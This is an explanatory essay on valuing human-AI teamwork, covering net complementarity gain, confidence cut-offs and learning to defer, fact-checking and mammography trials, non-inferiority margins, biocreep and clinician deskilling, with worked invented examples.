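In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán propose a price for synergy. They object that the usual definition gives the same credit to a tiny improvement won by long deliberation as to a large one that took no effort. Their *net complementarity gain* is

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \min(L_H, L_M) - L_T - \lambda c.$$

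Here $L_H$, $L_M$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the human, the model and the team (for example, the number of errors each makes). The cost of working together is $c$, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution considers worthwhile. If the institution measures losses in errors and costs in hours, then $\lambda = w/k$.

Team A makes 50 fewer errors than its better member, the person. If $c$ is the 100 hours that the team adds to her work, the net gain is positive when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 errors per hour, so an error must cost more than $2w$. Comparing the total costs of Team A and the human alone gives the same threshold. But the paper lets each institution decide what counts as a cost. If $c$ covers all 1,100 hours that Team A uses, an error must cost more than $22w$. A reported net gain therefore means little without a definition of $c$ and a value for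 $\lambda$, and the paper's reporting checklist includes both.

Ferrario and colleagues suggest three ways to set $\lambda$. An institution can follow an internal rule, such as requiring a certain improvement for each extra minute of review. It can also borrow from existing practice, such as the price health services put on a QALY, or consult experts and the people affected. Ferrario and colleagues expect hospitals to set a high $\lambda$ because interaction is expensive there. But serious errors are a reason to set it lower. If an error costs more, $w/k$ falls, and a hospital should accept more hours of work for the same improvement.

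A larger problem here is that Ferrario and colleagues define the measure only for teams that already beat both members, so Team B gets no score. Dropping that restriction and counting saved hours as a negative cost would fix this. Team B's net gain over the person would then be $-70 + 700\lambda$, which is positive when an error costs less than $10w$, the same condition as in the test against the human alone.

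### How selective automation works

Team B saves time by dividing the cases according to the model's confidence. An organisation can set up such a system in four steps:

1. The model answers every case and attaches a score to each answer.
2. Someone compares past scores with the right answers, to find out how often the model is right at each score.
3. The organisation chooses a cut-off. The model's answer stands when its score is above the cut-off.
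4. The remaining cases go to a person, with or without the model's answer.

There are several ways to get a score from a language model. For their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each statement was true or false. They divided the probability it gave to "true" as its next word by the combined probability of "true" and "false". They sorted these scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many of its answers agree.

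Moving the cut-off so that the model handles more cases saves human time but adds errors. In the invented example, suppose the 7,000 cases on which the model is confident fall into two groups. On the 4,000 where it is most confident, it makes 80 errors and the person would make 50. On the other 3,000, it makes 130 and she would make 90. The organisation can choose among four cut-offs.

| Cases that go to the person | Errors | Human hours | This step pays if an error costs more than |
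|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | 1,000 | 0 | |
| 3,000 (Team B) | 570 | 300 | $0.7w$ |
| 6,000 | 530 | 600 | $7.5w$ |
| 10,000 (human alone) | 500 | 1,000 | $13.3w$ |

The first 300 hours prevent 430 errors and the next 300 prevent only 40. If Team A were not available, the organisation would do better to move the cut-off in stages than to jump from Team B to the human alone at $10w$. Between $7.5w$ and $13.3w$, it should send 6,000 cases to the person. (With Team A available, that middle setting is never the cheapest.)

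### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off reflects how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how likely the person is to be wrong, so it can waste her time. If a scan is so blurred that she would be guessing too, reviewing it takes her six minutes and may not improve the result.

*Learning to defer* takes both quality and human time into account. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a version in which a system learns to answer cases and, at the same time, which ones to pass to an expert. Training penalizes the system for wrong decisions, whether it or the expert made them. Designers can add a penalty $c$ for each case passed on, which discourages the system from calling the expert too often.

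For a model that already exists, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. The system should pass on a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than $c$. If $p_M$ and $p_H$ are the chances that the model and the person get a case wrong, and she needs $t$ hours for it, this becomes

$$p_M - p_H > \frac{wt}{k}.$$

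In the invented case, $t$ is a tenth of an hour. If an hour of the person's time costs \$40 and an error costs \$100, the right-hand side is 0.04, so she should see a case only if the model is at least four percentage points more likely than she is to get it wrong. The gap is about 14 points on the hard cases and one point on the easy ones, so the rule selects Team B.

To use this rule, the organisation needs records of how well the person does on different kinds of cases, and those records may no longer predict her performance once the work changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the person's accuracy vary with how much work she has already done, and keeps her workload between a lower and an upper limit. This matters for Team B, whose person sees only hard cases all day.

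Strictly dividing cases between a person and a model can also waste useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on both a patient's vital signs, which the model has, and something in the oral medical history that only a doctor can obtain. Neither is useful alone, so whoever decides will be right only half the time, however the system divides the cases. But if the doctor passes on what the patient said, the model can use both and be right every time. Asking people for information may therefore be a better use of their time than asking them for decisions.

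### Selective automation in the fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured both people's accuracy and the time they spent on each statement, so their experiment can test both halves of the criterion. They chose the cut-offs by estimating $V(x)$, the share of statements people get right when they know that the model puts the probability of truth at $x$. A statement should go to a person only if $V(x)$ is higher than the model's accuracy alone, which would be $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger.

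People clearly helped when the model gave a statement a 50% probability of being true. When the model's probability was 24%, people were right about 73% of the time, but the model would have been right 76% of the time by answering "false". People did better than the model only when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and nearly half of the statements fell in that range.

The second stage had 2,000 new participants, and each judged eight statements under each arrangement. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the model decided by itself.

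| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything, with the model's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 |
| Model decides confident cases; people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% | 20 |

Nearly all the benefit came from letting the model decide the cases it was confident about, which raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points over people alone and cut their time by two thirds.

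Dividing the cases improves quality and saves human time, so the organisation doesn't have to trade one for the other here. The human work must still be worthwhile compared with using the model alone. For every hundred statements, the best team gets 1.6 more right than the model and uses about 33 minutes of human work. That is about 21 minutes for each error prevented, so involving people is justified if preventing an error is worth more than 21 minutes of their time. People who see advice on every statement take 45 seconds over each one and are slightly less accurate than the model, so that arrangement isn't justified however serious an error is.

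Agarwal and colleagues chose the cut-offs to maximise accuracy, without accounting for people's time. People spent about 44 seconds on each statement they received. If avoiding an error is worth an hour of work, a statement should go to a person only when this raises the chance of a right answer by at least 1.2 percentage points. This would narrow the range slightly, because people barely improve accuracy near 33% and 69%.

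Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how a better model changes how much human time it takes to prevent an error. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of work between Sol and people would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. If people still took 44 seconds per statement, they would spend about 25 minutes for each error they prevented, compared with about 15 minutes in the equivalent prediction for GPT-4o. The small improvement can still be worthwhile because it would take little human time in total.

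The 0.4-point improvement is doubtful, though. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. With so many flaws in the answer key, the experiment can't reliably detect such a small difference between the team and the model.

### Why partial automation may be cheapest

The invented organisation takes its model as given. A firm that can pay for a better one has another choice to make, and Li and colleagues study how far it should go. In their framework, the yearly cost of a task is

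$$C = w\tau Y\,[1-\delta\, r(a)] + \kappa(a,Y).$$

The task involves $Y$ decisions that each take a person $\tau$ hours. A computer could in principle take over a share $\delta$ of the work. A model with accuracy $a$ saves a fraction $r(a)$ of that share and costs $\kappa(a,Y)$ to build and run. As accuracy improves, labour costs fall, but the cost of the model rises at an increasing rate.

In a hypothetical example, a firm pays \$100,000 a year for work that a computer could do. A model that saves 80% of the work costs \$30,000, one that saves 95% costs \$60,000, and one that saves all of it costs \$200,000. Including the remaining human work, the firm's total costs would be \$50,000, \$65,000 and \$200,000, so it should buy the first model and keep people for the other 20% of the work. If ten such firms share the cost of a model, the 95% version becomes the cheapest, at \$11,000 per firm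 in total. If 100 firms share it, full automation is cheapest, at \$2,000 per firm.

Li and colleagues estimate $r(a)$ by treating a task as reducing uncertainty about the right answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts with 0.69 units of uncertainty and a worker normally reduces it to 0.14. If the model reduces it to 0.25, it has removed 0.44 of the 0.55 units the worker would have removed, or 80% of the work, and the person does the rest. Complicated tasks are harder to automate this way. In their calculations, a small model saves about 80% of the work of sorting images into two categories, but only 35% with 500 categories. A larger model saves 91% with two categories and 75% with 500.

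They applied this to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, using a 2023 survey of workers for the error rates that employers normally accept. If each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the labour cost of work that computer vision could do (the 11% mentioned earlier). Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. The total is small because there are so many small firms, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. If one system could serve the whole economy, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8% of the labour cost.

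Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the lasting outcome, but their results suggest that this depends heavily on each firm paying for its own system. A firm that rents a general-purpose model shares its cost with the provider's other customers, which probably puts it closer to the second scenario than the first.

The framework also assumes that human and AI work are perfect substitutes, so that a person needs the same effort to remove a unit of uncertainty whether or not the model has already removed others. This assumption is convenient but questionable, since a radiologist given a short list of likely findings may still have to examine the whole scan. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o was more accurate than people working alone, so under this framework it should have replaced all their work. But showing people its probabilities reduced their time by only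 about 8%. Much of the predicted saving may therefore appear only when the model decides some cases or subtasks by itself.

The framework also assumes that the finished work must be as good as what people normally produce. It therefore leaves out Team A, which improves quality, and Team B, which sacrifices some of it. If firms accepted slightly more errors, partial automation would be worthwhile for more tasks than the 11% figure implies.

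### What freed time is worth

All these calculations depend on $w$, which should be the value of whatever the person does with an hour freed from this task, not her wage.

If staff are scarce, an hour of a person's time can be worth far more than the wage. Suppose the organisation can get only 300 hours of the person's time. Working alone, she could judge 3,000 of the 10,000 cases, and the other 7,000 would get no decision. Team B's 70 extra errors compared with the human alone are then irrelevant, because she can't judge all the cases alone in the time available. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who works with a tool that compares voices on recordings. Another round of checking might improve her result slightly, but she lacks the time for it, and the delay can hold up investigations and court hearings. Her laboratory should count those delays as well as her salary when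 it values her time.

The scarcity of human time also varies from hour to hour, so the best cut-off does too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue for human experts. The system incurs a penalty for every wrong answer, every question it passes on, and every question that is waiting. Since a new question can delay those that come later, passing it on adds a larger penalty when the queue is long. In one simple version, the experts have an even chance of finishing one question in each period, and each waiting question adds a penalty of 1 unit per period. Adding a question to an empty queue then raises the expected waiting penalty by 2 units, and adding one to a queue of ten raises it by 22. The model should therefore keep more of its doubtful answers when the experts are busy.

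Saketos and colleagues tested this with medical exam questions. A system that ignored the queue did as well as one that accounted for it when the experts could clear each question before the next one arrived, but much worse when questions piled up. They assume that the experts are always right. Experts who hurry to clear a backlog may make more mistakes, which would be another reason to send them fewer questions.

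If staff would sit idle during the time they save, an hour saved is worth almost nothing. A hospital that must keep a radiologist on site for emergencies pays her whether or not she reads routine scans in between. As long as she has time to spare, $w$ is close to zero and the hospital should prefer something like Team A, which makes the fewest errors. Time saved in small pieces can also be worth almost nothing, because six minutes here and there may not be enough for anyone to do anything else.

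If the organisation dismisses the staff it no longer needs, it saves their wages and other employment costs. Li and colleagues value saved labour this way, multiplying wages by about 1.45 to cover the other costs. The saving depends on what the organisation was paying. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* includes a scenario in which a breast-screening programme pays an outside company €4.80 per examination for readings. Using AI there increased the cost of screening by €31,752. Once the analysis included the cost of treating cancer, AI saved €28,120 overall, but that saving came from better health rather than cheaper reading.

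An employer's saving on wages is not necessarily a gain for society. If a dismissed fact-checker soon finds other useful work, her former wage is a reasonable estimate of what her time is worth. If she stays unemployed, much of the employer's saving is her loss. Li and colleagues hold wages and the set of available tasks fixed, so their calculations can't show which will happen. They cite a study of firms by Hampole and colleagues, which found that productivity gains and moves into other work largely offset the labour that AI replaced. That finding is an average across firms, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular worker will find another job.

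Dismissing staff also makes the choice harder to reverse. If the model gets worse because the cases change, an organisation that has moved its staff to other work can bring them back to decide more of the cases. One that has dismissed them must hire and train replacements, and accept the extra errors in the meantime. An organisation should subtract something for that risk from the wages it expects to save by dismissing people.

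## Testing whether a labour-saving team is good enough

A real organisation would have to estimate Team B's yearly errors, which we have so far assumed to be 570, from a trial in which chance could make the team look better or worse than it is. With 700 hours to gain, it would also be tempted to call almost any loss of quality small after seeing the results. Medical researchers guard against both problems with a *non-inferiority trial*. Before collecting any data, they set the largest loss of quality they would accept (the non-inferiority margin), and then test whether the true loss is smaller.

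### The margin and the decision rule

Suppose the organisation sets a margin of 1 percentage point. The person alone gets 5% of cases wrong, so Team B may get up to 6% wrong, or 100 more errors a year. (Accepting 100 errors in return for 700 hours implies that an error costs no more than seven hours of work.) The trial then has four steps:

1. The organisation assigns cases at random to the person alone or to Team B, with $n$ cases in each group.
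2. It checks every decision against the right answer and works out the two error rates, $p_H$ and $p_T$.
3. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the extra errors:

$$(p_T-p_H)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)+p_H(1-p_H)}{n}}$$

4. It accepts Team B only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

Under this rule, a team whose true loss equals the margin would pass only about 2.5% of the time.

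An ordinary trial starts from the assumption that there is no difference and tests for evidence against it. A trial that is too small will usually find none, and researchers may then report "no significant difference" as if they had shown that the two arrangements were equally good. A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, so a lack of evidence counts against the new arrangement. A carelessly run trial can still help a bad team to pass, for example if people in the comparison group also look at the model's output, which makes the two groups more alike.

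### How sample size decides the result

Team B's true loss is 0.7 percentage points, which is inside the margin. The table shows the conclusion each of three trials would support if its observed loss were also exactly 0.7 points.

| Cases in each group | Extra errors, 95% interval (percentage points) | Significantly worse? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.69 to 2.09 | No | Not shown |
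| 10,000 | 0.08 to 1.32 | Yes | Not shown |
| 50,000 | 0.42 to 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest trial shows no significant difference, but its data are compatible with 209 extra errors a year, twice what the organisation would accept. In the largest trial, Team B is both significantly worse and non-inferior. Both results can hold because the team is worse by an amount the organisation had agreed to accept.

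The loss measured in a real trial would be somewhat more or less than 0.7 points. For an 80% chance of passing, the organisation would need about 88,000 cases in each group, which would take more than 17 years to collect. If Team B were exactly as good as the person, about 7,500 in each group would be enough. The closer the true loss is to the margin, the more cases it takes to tell them apart.

A paired trial, which runs every case through both arrangements, needs far fewer cases. The person decides the 3,000 hard cases under either arrangement, so the results can differ only on the easy ones. Suppose that she and the model both get 40 of the easy cases wrong, she alone gets another 100 wrong, and the model alone gets another 170 wrong. A year's 10,000 cases would then give an interval of 0.38 to 1.02 points, which just misses the margin, and about 23,500 cases would give an 80% chance of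 passing. But the trial saves no labour while it runs, because the person has to judge every case. It also measures her accuracy while she is still in full practice.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a mammogram by itself.

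*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a harder test than counting the cancers found at screening, because a programme can raise that count by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

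The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if its rate of interval cancers was shown to be less than a fifth higher than the rate without AI. The observed rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper limit of 1.18 is just below 1.20, AI-supported screening was non-inferior, but it would have failed the test with a margin of 15%.

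The trial included more than 100,000 women, but the rates amount to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the trial didn't establish any reduction.

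It did show that AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with the same 98.5% specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2% in an earlier analysis of the trial. It also notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless tumours.

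The AI-supported team therefore achieved augmentation and saved a great deal of work. It may well have met both criteria, but both require a comparison with the AI system deciding alone, and the trial had no such group.

### Larger and bolder tests

A German study was more than four times as large but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used AI with 201,079 whose radiologists didn't. The software tagged some mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" warned radiologists when they were about to clear a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious.

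With a margin of 10%, AI support would count as non-inferior if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in cancer detection was above −10%, and as superior if it was above zero. Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Slightly fewer women in the AI group had to come back for more tests.

The size of that increase depends on a statistical correction. The radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the others. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and weight the cases to make the groups comparable. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

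Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the study shows augmentation but no measured saving of labour. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among the nearly 155,000 mammograms tagged as normal. At the study's average reading time, reading all of these twice would take about 3,400 hours.

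A Spanish trial tested Team B's division of labour on 31,301 women. The AI system cleared low-risk mammograms without any radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, as Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower than with standard reading, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, so for each additional cancer found, about seven more women had to return for tests. The trial was paired, so every woman also had a standard double reading, according to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer. This trial also did not test the AI system alone.

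### What a model-alone comparison adds

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing all three options. In this paired study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of first readers would have found.

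| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI system | 246 |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the AI system | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI system found more cancers than either two radiologists or the AI system as sole first reader. Part of that gain is automatic rather than evidence of synergy. If a flag from either reader sends a case forward, adding a reader can't reduce the number of cancers found or the number of false alarms, so a test of synergy has to count both. The "AI system" row also isn't a model-alone result, because radiologists made the final decision on every case the system flagged.

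*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides a true model-alone result. The researchers ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services and counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of these cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the first reader's 95.2%. It also flagged more cancers than the human readers' final decision after arbitration.

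*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested the same system as part of a team at two of those services. After human arbitration, the team found 49.2% of the cancers with a specificity of 96.8%. The team seems to have raised about 25 fewer false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the AI system alone but missed more cancers, though the comparison is rough because the other three services may differ. Whether the team is better depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

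The arbiters overruled the system on 93 women who turned out to have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. Not all of these mistakes were avoidable, because the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location the researchers knew.

The table sums up how the studies bear on the two criteria. "People alone" means two readers without AI.

| Study | Quality against people alone | Human work | Model alone | Finding |
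|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | More cancers found, same specificity | 44% less | Not tested | Augmentation with less work |
| Eisemann and colleagues | More cancers found, similar recalls | No measured saving | Not tested | Augmentation |
| Spanish trial, in Allegretto | More cancers found, more recalls | 64% less | Not tested | Less work; quality depends on the cost of a recall |
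| Dembrower and colleagues | 4% more cancers found | One first reader replaced | As first reader only | Non-inferior with less work |
| *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader* | Slightly better on both measures | 40% less reading time | In a separate study | Non-inferior with less work |

None of these trials shows that a team achieves synergy or meets the whole semi-automation criterion. This matters in practice because *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* found that AI alone was the best value. If a trial compares a team only with people, a health service can't learn from it whether to keep the remaining reader.

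### Screening papers for systematic reviews

The aim of a systematic review is to gather every study relevant to a question. A database search may return 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, and two people usually read every title and abstract. In semi-automated screening, software ranks the records by how relevant they seem. People then read from the top of the list and stop before the end.

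Cohen, Hersh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Workload in Systematic Review Preparation Using Automated Citation Classification*, introduced the usual measure of the saving, *work saved over sampling*:

$$\text{WSS}=\frac{\text{records that nobody reads}}{\text{all records}}-(1-\text{recall})$$

Recall is the share of relevant records that people find. The formula subtracts the share they miss, because anyone can save some work by accepting some losses. A person who reads a random 95% of the records saves 5% of the work but misses about 5% of the relevant records, so she scores about zero. If the software lets people find 190 of the 200 relevant records by reading only the top 4,000 of 10,000, they skip 60% of the reading and miss 5% of the relevant records, so the score is 55%.

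The measure also works for mammograms. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, which used Norwegian data, considers a rule that leaves 77.0% of mammograms to AI and misses 4.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found. The rule's work saved over sampling is about 72%. A more cautious rule would leave 55.4% of mammograms to AI and miss 2.2% of those cancers.

Researchers usually report the measure at 95% recall, the level that Cohen and colleagues assumed reviewers would need. That means accepting the loss of one relevant paper in twenty, which is easier to defend because human reviewers miss papers too. Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) found that single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies when screening abstracts, while pairs missed about 3%. A team with 95% recall would therefore miss fewer papers than one reviewer and slightly more than two. Reviewers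 also find some missed papers later in the reference lists of other papers. Still, a missed paper could be the largest trial on the question, and recall counts every paper equally.

Recall is also hard to measure in practice, because researchers can calculate it only after someone has read every record. People who stop after 4,000 records don't know whether they have missed ten relevant papers or fifty. They can check a random sample of the 6,000 unread records, but to be 95% confident that no more than ten relevant ones remain, they would have to read about 1,430 and find none. If ten did remain, they would find two or three on average in a sample that size. So when a system only just reaches 95% recall, researchers can rarely prove that it does, for the same reason that Team B needs such a large trial.

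Language models can judge each record directly instead of ranking the list. *Performance of a Large Language Model in Screening Citations* (Oami, Okada and Nakada, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo identified 75% of the relevant papers for a guideline on sepsis, and 91% with revised instructions. Neither figure meets the 95% standard. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a later system that found 96.7% of relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of people. The system and the people were about equally good at rejecting irrelevant papers.

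In that comparison the model alone passed a standard that two people failed, so a labour-saving team would have to improve on the model, and coming close to people would no longer be enough. A person might still be worth adding to read the papers the model includes. If the model wrongly included about 2% of 9,800 irrelevant records, the person could remove those 200 or so in far less time than screening the whole list.

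### Margins chosen for convenience

Researchers have a strong reason to choose a wide margin, because halving it roughly quadruples the sample size a trial needs, even when the two arrangements are equally good. The breast-screening studies used margins of 5 percentage points and of 10%, 15% and 20% for much the same decision.

Dembrower and colleagues give a reason for their 15% margin. An earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter, and a group of radiologists and statisticians agreed to use that figure. It keeps any loss of sensitivity within the range that patients already face. But that range includes the least sensitive radiologists, so if a programme's average sensitivity fell by 15%, every patient would get about the sensitivity that patients with a weak reader get now.

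The 5-point margin of Kelly and colleagues was stricter for sensitivity than for specificity. It would have allowed the AI system to find about 11% fewer cancers than the first reader, but also to double the false alarms, from 4.8% of healthy women to 9.8%. Specificity actually fell by only 0.9 points, so the system would have passed a much stricter test. The confidence interval is more useful than the verdict because readers who disagree with the margin can use it to apply their own.

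A trial's result also applies only to the system and cases tested. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI system in the background at two working services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women in the first weeks, several percentage points more than planned. They had set its cut-off using 2016 mammograms and had to change it. Software updates can instead improve the result. A newer version of the system from the MASAI trial gives its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, according to *Performance across different versions*, though it does no better on interval cancers.

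### Small losses that add up

Suppose Team B passes its trial and becomes the normal arrangement. A few years later, the organisation tests a cheaper team against Team B with the same 1-point margin, and later tests a still cheaper team against that one. If each of the three teams has an error rate 0.7 points higher than the arrangement it replaces, each can pass, but the rate rises from the person's 5.0% to 5.7%, then 6.4%, then 7.1%. The organisation now makes 210 more errors a year than the person did, although it never agreed to accept more than 100 extra. Statisticians call this gradual decline *biocreep*.

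The obvious remedy is to compare every new team with the original standard, the person working alone. This requires someone who can still do the whole job as well as that person did before the first team took over.

### When the human baseline falls

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the tool with those done without AI in the three months after.

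The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes the computer scientist Catherine Menon, who calls the finding the first real-world evidence that might indicate a loss of skill from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy.

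The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the centres introduced the tool to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, and these adenomas matter more for cancer.

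Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. A change of habit is perhaps more likely, as they may have begun to wait for the tool's marks instead of searching the whole screen. Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses to test, not a definitive result, in a reply to critics published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Sánchez also treats the finding as a signal from a single study with a weak design.

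If the effect is real, it would also distort trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in a trial's comparison group may already have become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. At the Polish centres, a tool that only restored detection to 28.4% would have appeared to raise it by six points. The same concern applies to the German mammography study, where radiologists typically read some cases with AI and others without. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* that most studies can't detect such a change because they test people at a single point in time.

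In the invented case, a decline in the person's skill could mislead the organisation. Suppose that after some years with Team B, she makes a fifth more errors on every kind of case. Alone, she would now make 600 errors a year instead of 500. Team B would make 642, which is 72 more than before, because she also does worse on the 3,000 hard cases she handles for the team. In a new trial, Team B would lose only 0.42 points against the person, down from 0.7, so it would seem to have improved. Against her original 500 errors, the loss is 1.42 points, well outside the margin.

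Van de Sande and colleagues are less worried. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people can use their attention elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or gives misleading output. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

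For Team B, this could mean sending the person a random 5% of the easy cases without the model's answer. That is 350 cases and 35 hours a year, a twentieth of the time saved. She would keep some practice on easy cases, and the organisation could compare her answers with the model's. But at her original error rate she would make only about seven errors a year, so the organisation could detect a collapse in her skill from a year's results but would probably miss a decline of a fifth.

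## Putting serious errors and attitudes to risk into the measure

Breast-screening trials report missed cancers and needless recalls separately because the two cause very different harm. The error totals in the invented example have so far combined both kinds of error. Suppose they divide into *misses* (positive cases marked negative) and *false alarms* (negative cases marked positive) as follows.

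| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Model alone | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Team B | 60 | 510 | 570 |

Team B makes 70 more errors than the person but misses 40 fewer positives. If a miss is $r$ times as bad as a false alarm, Team B does less damage than the person when

$$60r+510<100r+400,$$

which means when $r$ is above 2.75. Team B also beats the model on both kinds of error. So for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm, Team B achieves synergy, although by a plain count of errors it didn't even achieve augmentation.

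The difference comes from the 7,000 easy cases that the model decides. Because the model flags anything slightly suspicious, it misses only 10 positives in these cases but raises 200 false alarms. The person would miss 50 positives and raise 90 false alarms.

Now suppose the organisation sets the model less cautiously, so that on the easy cases it misses 110 positives and raises 100 false alarms. Team B still makes 570 errors, but they are now 160 misses and 410 false alarms. It makes more errors of both kinds than the person, so it does worse on errors at every value of $r$, and only the saved time could justify it. At \$40 an hour and \$100 for a false alarm, the 700 saved hours would make up for the extra errors if a miss cost less than \$450. Both versions of Team B are 94.3% accurate, so they would look the same in a study that reported only accuracy.

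### From the cost of errors to a decision threshold

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the standard formula for the expected cost of errors. If a miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, the average cost per case is

$$c_M\,\pi\,m+c_F\,(1-\pi)\,f.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive, $m$ is the share of positives missed, and $f$ is the share of negatives flagged. The cautious Team B misses 6% of positives and flags about 5.7% of negatives. If a miss has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, the team's weighted error is 0.111 per case, compared with 0.140 for the person.

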